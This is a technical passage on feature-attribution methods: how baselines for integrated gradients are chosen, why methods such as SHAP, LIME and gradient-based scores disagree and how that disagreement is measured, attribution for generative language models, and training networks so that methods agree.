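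### What can stand for absence

A network with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 numbers, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. Each possible replacement implies a different definition of what it means for a feature to be absent.

A constant baseline assumes that one value means a feature is absent. That is reasonable for a count, where zero means there were none. It makes less sense for a table that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, because zero is then one of the categories. The table is an example from *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021).

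The maximum distance baseline avoids the blind spot by setting every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its actual value, so the difference between a pixel and its baseline is never near zero. But the result is a crude negative of the original picture. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the image, so the explanation no longer compares the image with a lack of information. The baseline also changes abruptly at mid-grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.49 has a baseline of 1, while a pixel at 0.51 has a baseline of 0.

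A blurred copy of the image represents absence as loss of detail, which matches how people think of an unclear picture. But blurring hardly changes a pixel in the middle of an evenly coloured area, so IG gives more credit to edges and fine texture, and credits a large plain object mainly for its outline. The user also has to choose the blur strength.

A uniform noise baseline gives every pixel a random value from the valid range, on the idea that a missing pixel could have had any value. In a single noise image, some pixels will by chance be close to their values in the input and get attributions near zero, so the attribution map contains speckles that change with every draw.

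Gaussian noise is also random, but it centres each pixel's distribution on the pixel's actual value. The spread σ controls how much of the picture disappears. With a very large σ, and values cut off at the ends of the valid range, Gaussian noise approaches uniform noise. With a small σ, the picture remains visible, so the baseline barely represents absence, and by completeness the scores sum to only a small difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

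One way to make the baseline reflect the network's training data is to average all the training cases, so that a feature gets credit for being unusual. But the average may not resemble any real case. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that the mean state of a weather system may never occur, which is a problem for a network trained only on states that do. Even between two realistic states, the straight line that IG follows can pass through states with no physical meaning.

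### Expected gradients

The other way to use training data is to compute IG from many training cases, one at a time, and average the scores. Erion and colleagues proposed this method under the name expected gradients. For a distribution D of baselines, the definition is

score of feature i = E [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and over α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A program doesn't need to compute a full IG for each baseline. It draws a baseline and a single point on the line to the input, computes one gradient there, and repeats. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws per image. They note that expected gradients needs more draws than IG before the scores settle, because it averages over baselines as well as along lines.

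The scores still satisfy completeness, now relative to the average output over the baselines. Averaging also removes most of the blind spot. A black pixel scores zero relative to a training image that is black in the same place, but most training images aren't, and those contribute to the pixel's average score.

Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this approach has "simply postponed the problem". To a large extent it has, because the user now has to choose D. In the worked function at (2, 1), with the baseline for x2 kept at 0, expected gradients gives (0.5, 0.3) if D spreads the baseline for x1 evenly between 0 and 1, but (0, 0.3) if D spreads it evenly between 1 and 2. The ranking depends on the distribution just as it depended on the single baseline. A bank would face the same choice in deciding whether to compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with the successful ones.

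A distribution of baselines drawn from the training data is easier to defend than a black image because it is less arbitrary and can also be used with tables and text. But the training data depends on decisions about what to collect, and baselines drawn from a different collection would give different attribution scores for the same network.

### Whether the replacement should fit the other features

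Marginal replacement draws values for the absent features without regard to the features that are present, while conditional replacement draws them from cases that match the present features. The two methods can give quite different scores when features are correlated.

Suppose two thermometers, x1 and x2, always show the same reading, which is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. One network outputs the reading of x1, and another outputs the reading of x2. Both thermometers now show 1. To compute Shapley values for the first network with marginal replacement, we start from its average output when both readings are absent, which is 0.5. Adding x1 raises the output to 1 and adding x2 changes nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0). Under conditional replacement, knowing either reading raises the output to 1, because a reading of 1 on x2 implies the same on x1. Whichever feature is added first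 therefore gets the full 0.5, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25.

| Replacement | Network that outputs x1 | Network that outputs x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Marginal replacement distinguishes the two networks only by running them on inputs where the thermometers disagree, which never occur. The networks' behaviour on those inputs is known in this example, but for a trained network it may be little more than an accident of training. Higgs and colleagues warn that replacing the variables of a dynamical system independently will usually produce states the system can't reach, and that the resulting explanations may be misleading.

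Conditional replacement keeps the inputs realistic, but it gives credit to a thermometer the network ignores, which the dummy axiom forbids. It also requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and that estimate can be wrong. Sturmfels and colleagues mention a wider debate about whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and the table shows why one score can't be both. An engineer deciding which sensor to repair needs the marginal scores, while a scientist studying which measurements carry information about the outcome has more use for the conditional ones.

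Expected gradients with training data is a marginal method because it draws each baseline independently of the input being explained. Each baseline is a complete training example, so its features are consistent with one another. Uniform and Gaussian noise baselines draw every pixel separately, which also breaks the correlations between neighbouring pixels.

### The same pictures in two encodings

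The choice of zero as a baseline looks harmless until someone changes what zero stands for. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built an experiment around this. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons each on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. Then they made a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The second network needed no new training. They kept all the weights and adjusted only the constants that the first layer adds to its sums:

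new constant = old constant − w · m

Here w stands for a neuron's weights and m for the shift, which in this case is −1 for every pixel. The adjustment cancels the shift exactly, so every neuron has the same activation as before and every picture gets the same output. Both networks classify 98.3 percent of the digits correctly.

Both networks necessarily had the same gradients, but gradient×input and IG from a baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks. Suppose the first network computes 3·x for a white pixel, where x = 1, so gradient×input gives 3. The second network computes 3·x + 3 and receives the same white pixel as x = 0, so its output is also 3 but gradient×input gives 0. A baseline of zeros is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second, so the black background scores zero in the first map and the pure white strokes of the digit score zero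 in the second.

IG gave matching maps for the two networks when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value is 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other, so the baseline is black in both. Kindermans and colleagues then looked for a shift that would make the maps differ even with this baseline. They added a faint pattern to every picture instead of subtracting the same number everywhere, and again adjusted the constants to cancel it. The first pattern was a checkered box and the second was a hand-drawn cat. They chose the cat pattern so that gradient×input would produce a cat as the explanation for one particular digit, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient×input and from IG with either baseline. PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference point from how the inputs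 vary together, was unaffected because adding the same pattern to every picture doesn't change how the pictures vary.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attribution methods should satisfy a further axiom, input invariance. Under this axiom, a change to the inputs that doesn't affect the network shouldn't affect the scores. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case because it compares networks that give the same output for the same numbers, and the two networks here receive different numbers for the same picture.

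The experiment shows a problem with careless baselines more than with IG itself. If the user applies the shift to the baseline as well as to the pictures, x − x′ is unchanged, the line passes through the same pictures as before, and IG gives exactly the same scores. The cat appeared because the cat pattern was now the second network's equivalent of a black image, while the baseline was still a uniform image. A user who knows about the shift can correct for it. But shifting the inputs is a routine step in preparing data, often hidden in a software library, and nothing in the scores reveals the mistake to a user who overlooks it. A cat is easy to notice in a picture, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion would be harder to spot in a model of sound or language.

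Higgs and colleagues describe a case in which routine preprocessing changed the baseline without anyone choosing a new one. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a model of chaos. In the original units, the system never visits the all-zero state, so gradient×input explains how the forecast departs from an impossible state. After the usual standardization, which subtracts each variable's mean, zero represents the average state, so the same method instead explains departures from the average.

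### Trials of several baselines

Several groups have run experiments to find out which baseline is best. They mostly use removal tests, which replace the highest-scoring features and measure how fast the network's performance falls. A steep fall suggests that the network relies on those features. The test itself also requires a choice of baseline, because the removed features must be replaced with some other values.

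Sturmfels and colleagues removed pixels from 1,000 photographs that the image classifier Inception V4 had recognised correctly. Attribution scores computed with baselines from training data and uniform noise did better than most others. Scores from the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so a baseline may do well partly because it resembles the test. Sturmfels and colleagues draw no conclusion about which baseline is best.

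Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, 2020) compared black and uniform noise baselines on 1,000 photographs and two image classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. They replaced the 30 most important squares of 15 by 15 pixels with noise, one at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output as it fell. A smaller area is better.

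| Baseline for IG | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 23.63 | 22.87 |
| One noise image | 21.51 | 21.05 |
| Average over 20 noise images | 21.43 | 21.02 |

The noise baseline did better than the black one on both networks, though the test also replaced pixels with noise. Averaging over 20 noise images made the maps noticeably smoother but barely better at finding the pixels that mattered. Goh and colleagues argue that black images and noise images are both unlike anything in the training data, and that there may be no fixed baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data. Their method, SmoothTaylor, uses no fixed baseline and averages over random points near the input, but the user has to choose how near.

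Haug and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on tabular data in this section. They tested six baselines (constant, maximum distance, blurred, Gaussian, uniform, and an expectation over training cases) with IG, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. The five datasets covered motion sensors, card fraud, crime rates, spam and the risk of reoffending, and ranged from 1,993 to 50,000 cases and from 11 to 561 features. KernelSHAP explained a support vector machine, and the other methods explained a network with one hidden layer. Haug and colleagues replaced the top-scoring features with random noise and tracked the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that remains useful when one class is rare.

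No baseline was consistently the best. The constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines were competitive on average, while the maximum distance and uniform baselines often did little or no better than a random control. The fraud data was an exception, with all six doing equally well. Uniform noise had done well on photographs but was among the worst baselines for tabular data, even though this test also replaced features with noise. Similarity between the baseline and the replacement values therefore can't explain all the results.

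Haug and colleagues suspect that baselines work better the closer they stay to the distribution of the data. A row of independent random values may describe a person who couldn't exist, and the maximum distance baseline may be an extreme outlier. The way Haug and colleagues prepared the data fits this explanation. They standardized the continuous features, which made a constant baseline of zero the average case, a much more sensible reference than zero income or zero age. Constant baselines may not perform as well on raw data. The blurred baseline has no natural meaning in a table, where the order of the columns is arbitrary, so they had to average it over 1,000 random orders. It then performed almost identically to the constant baseline.

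### A rule based on the decision boundary

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the network's own output to define a neutral baseline. The decision boundary of a two-class network is the set of inputs for which it gives each class a probability of 0.5. According to the guidelines, a good baseline is the boundary point closest to the input and lies within the region where the data are.

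A search procedure finds the boundary points. It starts at a data point and checks which class the network predicts. It then picks a random example of the other class and steps towards it, with a step length proportional to how far the predicted probability is from 0.5. If the step crosses the boundary, the next one heads back towards the original class. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5, and the search stops when it is close enough. Repeated runs produce many boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest to the input.

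Morasso and colleagues tested this on four synthetic datasets: two with two features each, one with three features, and one with 2,500 simulated brain images in which only 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. The networks classified between 97.9 and 99.5 percent of cases correctly. On the datasets with two features, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a tool that computes it exactly. Every feature got a positive IG score when the baseline was the nearest boundary point. Baselines outside the data or far away along the boundary gave both positive and negative scores.

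Morasso and colleagues take the positive scores as a sign of accuracy, but for a simple network they follow from the geometry. If the output is a linear function f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ and the boundary is where f is zero, the nearest boundary point lies in the direction of the weights. IG then gives

score of feature i = f(x) × wᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²

A square can't be negative, so all scores have the same sign as f(x). More surprisingly, each feature's share of the total is the same for every input. For example, if f = x1 + 2·x2, the inputs (4, 0) and (0, 2) both have an output of 4, and the nearest-point rule gives both the scores (0.8, 3.2). A baseline of (0, 0), which is also on the boundary, gives (4, 0) for the first input and (0, 4) for the second.

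Both pairs of answers are valid. The nearest boundary point shows how to reverse the decision with the smallest overall change, and x2 is always the more effective feature to change because its weight is larger. The zero baseline shows which feature produced the output in this case. The guidelines are sensible for someone who wants to know what would change a decision, but they don't establish that other baselines give corrupted scores. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the guidelines covers only IG, two classes and artificial data.

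### The baseline as part of the question

The usual defence of attribution methods is that the question "Why is the output 15.4?" is incomplete until a baseline supplies a comparison, as in "Why is the output 15.4 rather than 14.1?" On this view, different scores from two baselines don't conflict, because they answer different questions.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) make this case in *Carefully choose the baseline*, using 80 climate model simulations of the years 1850 to 2100. They trained a small network on 70 of them. Given a 10,512-pixel map of one year's temperatures, the network estimates the global mean temperature for that year, averaged over all the simulations. It therefore has to detect the warming common to all of them and ignore the random weather in any single one. Its average error on the 10 test simulations was 0.068°C. The network predicted 15.4°C for a map of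 2022, and Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction using four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the strongest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
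| Average of 2070–2100 | about 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas contribute a lot when the baseline is the nineteenth century but little when it is zero, in which case much of the credit goes to the tropics. Both results make sense, because the tropics hold the heat that keeps the planet above freezing, while the Himalayas are among the places the network uses to detect warming. The polar regions warmed strongly between the nineteenth century and 2022 but got scores near zero, so the maps show more than the difference in temperature. Polar temperatures may vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide.

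IG and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, and nearly all of the variation in this experiment came from the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement between methods to the simple network and the nearly linear task, so it may not hold for larger models.

The defence is convincing when the user has a comparison in mind. A climate scientist who asks about warming since 1850 has already named the baseline. Higgs and colleagues give a less clear example from weather forecasting, where the baseline could be the long-term average for the date, an earlier forecast, or another member of the same ensemble (a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points). A forecaster who asks why tomorrow will be so warm could mean any of these. The disagreement disappears once the forecaster says which.

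The disagreement is harder to resolve when two baselines fit the same question. Suppose someone asks why the worked function has a higher output at (2, 1) than in a typical case. In the data, x2 is always 0, and x1 is 0 in 40 percent of cases, 1 in 20 percent and 2 in 40 percent. The point (1, 0) is a natural choice of typical case, since it is both the mean and the median and occurs in the data. IG from there gives (0, 0.3), which attributes the whole difference to x2. Comparing the input with every case and averaging the results, as expected gradients does, is just as natural, but it gives (0.4, 0.3), which ranks x1 first.

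A more precise question can resolve the disagreement. The mean case has an output of 1, while the average output over all cases is 0.6, so the two sets of scores explain different gaps. But the person who asked had no view on whether "typical" referred to the average input or the average output. The methods introduced that distinction, and nothing about the network or the data settles which meaning to use. Here the choice of baseline replaces a vague question with one of several precise ones, and the top-ranked feature depends on which.

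Mamalakis and colleagues expect less trouble with classifiers. They think a single baseline should be enough if it contains no information about any class, because the classes already supply the contrast, such as "camera rather than butterfly". However, many baselines meet that condition. Goh and colleagues got measurably different results with black images and noise images, although both leave a classifier without a clear answer. Similarly, the function x1 + 2·x2 equals zero at both (0, 0) and (3.2, −1.6), so both points are neutral baselines. For the input (4, 0), x1 accounts for all of the output relative to the first baseline, but x2 accounts for four fifths of it relative to the second.

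Mamalakis and colleagues advise stating the baseline with every set of scores and using the same baseline for every method in a comparison. This is easy to get wrong, because gradient×input and the standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation have a fixed baseline of zero, while users of IG and SHAP can choose theirs. For a linear model f = Σ wᵢxᵢ, gradient×input gives wᵢxᵢ, and IG from the average case x̂ gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ). These scores disagree even though the two methods are identical for this model when they share a baseline.

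## Measured agreement between methods, and how practitioners handle disagreement

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

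All but one of the interviewees said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear function while SHAP divides up a probability, so they didn't treat different scores as disagreement. Instead, 21 judged disagreement by whether the methods picked the same top features, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen checked whether a feature counts for or against the prediction, and 18 checked the order of the top features. Sixteen checked whether one particular feature outranks another, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called this "a clear disagreement."

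### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a bank's model approved a loan:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.50 | +6 |
| Debts | −0.40 | −1 |
| Savings | +0.30 | +5 |
| Age | +0.20 | −3 |
| Years in job | +0.10 | +4 |

Four of the measures use only each method's top k features, ranked by absolute score. With k = 4, method A's list is income, debts, savings and age, and method B's is income, savings, years in job and age. The other two use any set of features the user cares about, here all five.

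| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k lists | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists at the same position | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same position and sign | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 to 1 | 0.3 |
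| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 6/10 = 0.6 |

For n features, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The differences are 0, 3, 1, 0 and 2, so the sum of their squares is 14 and the coefficient is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

The same two explanations score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on the measure of agreement, so a score means little unless the measure is named. The number of features also matters, because it affects how much two rankings agree by chance. Two random rankings of seven features share 71 percent of their top five on average, and always share at least three of the five. They place the same feature in a given position only one time in seven.

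### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to the gradient, gradient×input, IG, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples. Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, with labels from commercial software that predicts reoffending. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by twenty features. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model on each table. They also used an image classifier, ResNet-18, and a network that sorts news sentences by topic.

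On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient×input agreed strongly with IG, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the last two. This held for every measure, value of k and model to which the gradient methods apply. The investment example had the same split, between the slope and the slope times the value. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked features in roughly opposite orders when explaining the neural network's predictions for several defendants.

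The methods also disagreed about the logistic regression, in some comparisons about as much as they did about the neural network. A logistic regression computes its logit as a weighted sum with weights anyone can read, so this disagreement can't come from uncertainty about what the model does. In other comparisons, the methods disagreed more about the neural network, and Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because complex models are harder to approximate with simple ones.

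Agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, partly because twenty features can be ordered in many more ways than seven. For text and images, the paper gives these figures:

| Data | Methods | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | most pairs | rank and signed rank agreement | below 0.1 |
| News | gradient and gradient×input | feature agreement | 0.61 |
| News | LIME and other methods | rank correlation | 0.4 to 0.6 |
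| News | KernelSHAP and other methods | rank correlation | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Image regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Image regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Image regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Image regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Image regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | rank agreement | 0.85 |
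| Image regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Image pixels | IG and SmoothGrad | rank correlation | 0.001 |

The rank agreement figures below 0.1 for news overstate the disagreement, partly because the measure is very strict. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every word moves down a place and rank agreement drops to zero. The researchers used the top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence, so random rankings would match at about one position in 44. The feature agreement of 0.61 is well above the 0.25 expected from random lists.

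Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement on images depends on whether the features are pixels or whole regions. Their figures can't isolate this effect, because the methods changed along with the features. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar, since both switch regions on and off and fit a linear function to the outputs. IG and SmoothGrad were on opposite sides of the split in the tabular data.

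Krishna and colleagues do not report a median rank correlation below 0.5, although Sarpong and Commey cite them for one. The study's results range from 0.001 to 0.90, so a median would summarize them poorly.

### How people choose between explanations

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on. The paper reports 24 participants in its introduction but 25 in its description of the study, 13 of them graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 working in industry. Each participant saw five pairs. According to the appendix, the researchers chose the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed best for each pair of methods. Even so, in 68 percent of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

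Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient×input in 7.0 percent of those that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Reputation seems to have mattered more than the scores. IG was among the four most popular methods, although its scores on this dataset are usually close to those of gradient×input.

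For another 32 percent of the reasons, participants said that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing this way is risky, because someone who keeps the explanation they expected will seldom discover that a model relies on something unexpected. One participant noticed that gradient×input gave weight only to age and race. An auditor would want to follow up on that result because it could be a sign of biased data.

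The study's best-known figure is that 86 percent of responses described either an arbitrary heuristic or no way of resolving disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as preferring well-documented software, five had no answer, and only two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample is small, and preferring a method with better theory isn't entirely arbitrary.

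In 38 percent of cases the participants declined to choose. One explained that "the two methods have different interpretations" and that the choice depended on whether the user wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's local behaviour. Choosing according to what the user wants to know fits the mathematics better than always using a favourite method.

### Language models

A year earlier, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had found disagreement among LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, two variants of SHAP and attention-based explanations in *Order in the Court*. Attention is the weight a language model gives to each token when it combines information. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In the loan example, tau is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

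Attribution methods disagree partly because they have different biases. To test for these biases, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated random sequences of 20 tokens, such as commas and full stops, and gave them random labels, so that there was nothing to learn. They then trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. Over many sequences, an unbiased method should rank each position first about equally often.

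On sequences of commas and full stops, the plain gradient's picks for ModernBERT clustered at the start of the text, at a distance of 0.66 from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. IG's distance was 0.16, though it picked full stops more often than commas. Both methods explained the same models, so the difference between them comes from the methods, not from any quirks the models may have picked up in training.

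In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread. The same was true for types of token in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues take this pattern as a cautious sign that outlying explanations are less reliable. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, a method far from it must also be far from them. The method that differed most also changed in a second experiment, in which the models learned to detect statements about causes. For sentences with causal content, it was IG on BERT and a version of SHAP on ModernBERT.

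Users of a large language model can also ask the model itself for attribution scores. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, did this with three models that judged whether two database records describe the same thing. The prompts requested a score for each feature without saying how to calculate it, so these scores, unlike those from IG, have no formula that people can check when they disagree. The scores were often unstable and matched the models' behaviour only weakly. When the researchers asked the models how they had produced the scores, the answers were largely inconsistent. Methods that alter the records and observe the prediction were more trustworthy but needed far more computation.

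None of these studies shows whether agreement has risen or fallen over the years, because they use different models, methods and measures, and none repeats an earlier measurement on newer models. The closest to a comparison over time is between BERT and the newer ModernBERT, and its result is mixed. On ModernBERT, the methods were more similar in which positions they favored on two of the three artificial datasets and less similar on the third. They were less similar in which types of token they favored on all three.

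### When low agreement is a conflict

Low agreement doesn't by itself mean that any of the scores are wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods by five choices:

- Value function: what the model's output is taken to be when only some features are present, for instance with marginal or conditional replacement.
- Reference: the baseline.
- Path: the route from the baseline to the input.
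- Perturbation distribution: which altered inputs the method tries, as in LIME.
- Conservation rule: what quantity a method such as layer-wise relevance propagation passes backwards through the layers.

They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model." They propose a protocol for anyone who finds two methods in disagreement:

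1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the same logit, and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

Many of the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues would fail the second step. The gradient has no baseline, whereas KernelSHAP needs one. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if those two methods agreed.

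The protocol is good for finding trivial causes of disagreement, but the principle behind it goes too far. Two methods that share every choice and have no approximation error will usually compute the same quantity, which leaves almost no room for them to differ. IG and the Shapley value divide the credit for x1·x2² differently from the same baseline, but under the principle this is not a real disagreement, because the methods use different paths. Under a strict reading, only bugs and sampling noise would count as real disagreements.

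The principle also does not account for what a difference between methods can reveal about the model. Gradient×input and IG from zero give identical scores for any linear function. For min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1), however, they give x1 scores of 0 and 1, respectively. The scores differ because the function levels off between the baseline and the input, so the gap reflects the function's shape as well as the choice of method.

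A better test of conflict is whether the two scores lead someone to expect different results from the same experiment. Suppose a user wants to know how far the output would fall if x1 were set to zero. Gradient×input suggests it wouldn't fall, and IG suggests it would fall by 1. The output does fall by 1, so gradient×input gives the wrong answer to this question.

By the same test, the interviewee's bankruptcy example may not be a conflict. A feature can have a negative gradient and a positive IG score at the same input, and both signs are correct. They conflict only if someone uses both to predict the effect of the same change.

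### Attribution contracts for generated text

A language model that writes an answer produces one token at a time and takes each new token back in as input. Its own earlier words can therefore receive credit for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things:

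- the number to explain, such as a logit or a probability;
- what stays fixed during the calculation;
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole sentence;
- the process that generates the text;
- which features may receive credit.

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so they should get credit when the goal is to explain how the model chose its next token. To find which word of the prompt "noir" comes from, the method should credit "black", keeping the French words in the input but not assigning them any credit.

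Nguyen computed IG for OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total attribution, the question 25 percent, and the general instructions 10 percent. Tokens that only format the chat received the rest. Concluding from this that the question mattered less than the model's own words would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The same mistake could lead someone who finds an invented fact in a summary to decide that the source document played no part, and then try to fix the wrong thing.

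Nguyen then varied one element of the contract at a time, keeping the method and model the same, and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens. The baseline was all zeros, except that earlier answer tokens, when held fixed, kept their real values.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
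| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Earlier answer tokens eligible and held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

IG can rank features differently for a token's probability than for its log-probability, even though a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. At any single point, the gradient of the probability p is p times the gradient of log p, so the plain gradient would rank the features identically. IG averages gradients along a line on which p changes, so the scores for p give more weight to the points where p is high. Two sets of scores that share a method, a baseline and a target token could therefore have a rank correlation of 0.47.

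OLMoE is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Switching between experts can break completeness. Suppose a network outputs x when x is below 0.5 and switches to an expert that outputs x + 1 above that. Between 0 and 1 the output rises by 2, but the gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch. IG therefore gives a score of 1 instead of 2, however many steps it uses.

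Nguyen measured this gap as a percentage of the change in output. When the router could choose experts again at each step along the line, the median gap on 60 questions was 56 percent with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When the experts were fixed to those chosen for the real input, the gap fell from 37 percent at 50 steps to 17 percent at 200. Jumps between experts explain much of the gap but not all. Fixing the experts also changes the function IG explains. In the small example, it restores completeness only for a network that always uses the second expert, and that network outputs 1 at the baseline instead of 0.

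The scores can still be useful when completeness fails. When Nguyen removed tokens in the order of their scores, with the router free to choose experts, the result was better than with random orders for 91 percent of the tokens explained. But users of such models can't assume that IG scores will add up correctly, or that more integration steps will improve a bad sum. The evidence covers short answers and mainly one model, although brief trials on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

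### Training a model so that methods agree

Another response to disagreement is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term grows as the correlation between two methods' scores falls, taking into account both raw scores and ranks. The user sets λ between 0 and 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the gradient and integrated gradients as the two methods, and trained small networks on tabular data about bank marketing, California housing and electricity.

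With λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and IG on new housing data rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy on the electricity data fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

The gradient and IG can agree if the slope at the input equals the average slope along the line from the baseline, so the penalty favours straighter functions. The networks did become closer to linear as λ increased. But linearity can't fully explain the improved agreement, because an ordinary penalty on large weights made networks similarly linear and barely improved agreement.

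Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check that the scores hadn't become meaningless. On the electricity data, LIME put a random feature in its top five for 11.8 percent of cases without the penalty and 9.1 percent with it. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the figure fell from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent. These results rule out a complete breakdown of the scores, but they don't show that the scores rank the useful features correctly. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true scores for comparison.

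They suggest that agreement can serve as a sanity check, since it makes the choice of method matter less. It does make the choice matter less, but agreement is good evidence for the scores only if it would be unlikely when the scores are wrong. Here training penalizes disagreement directly, so two methods can come to agree whether or not they are right. The improved agreement involving LIME and SmoothGrad is somewhat better evidence, because the penalty didn't include them. But all these methods respond to the shape of the same function, which training has altered.

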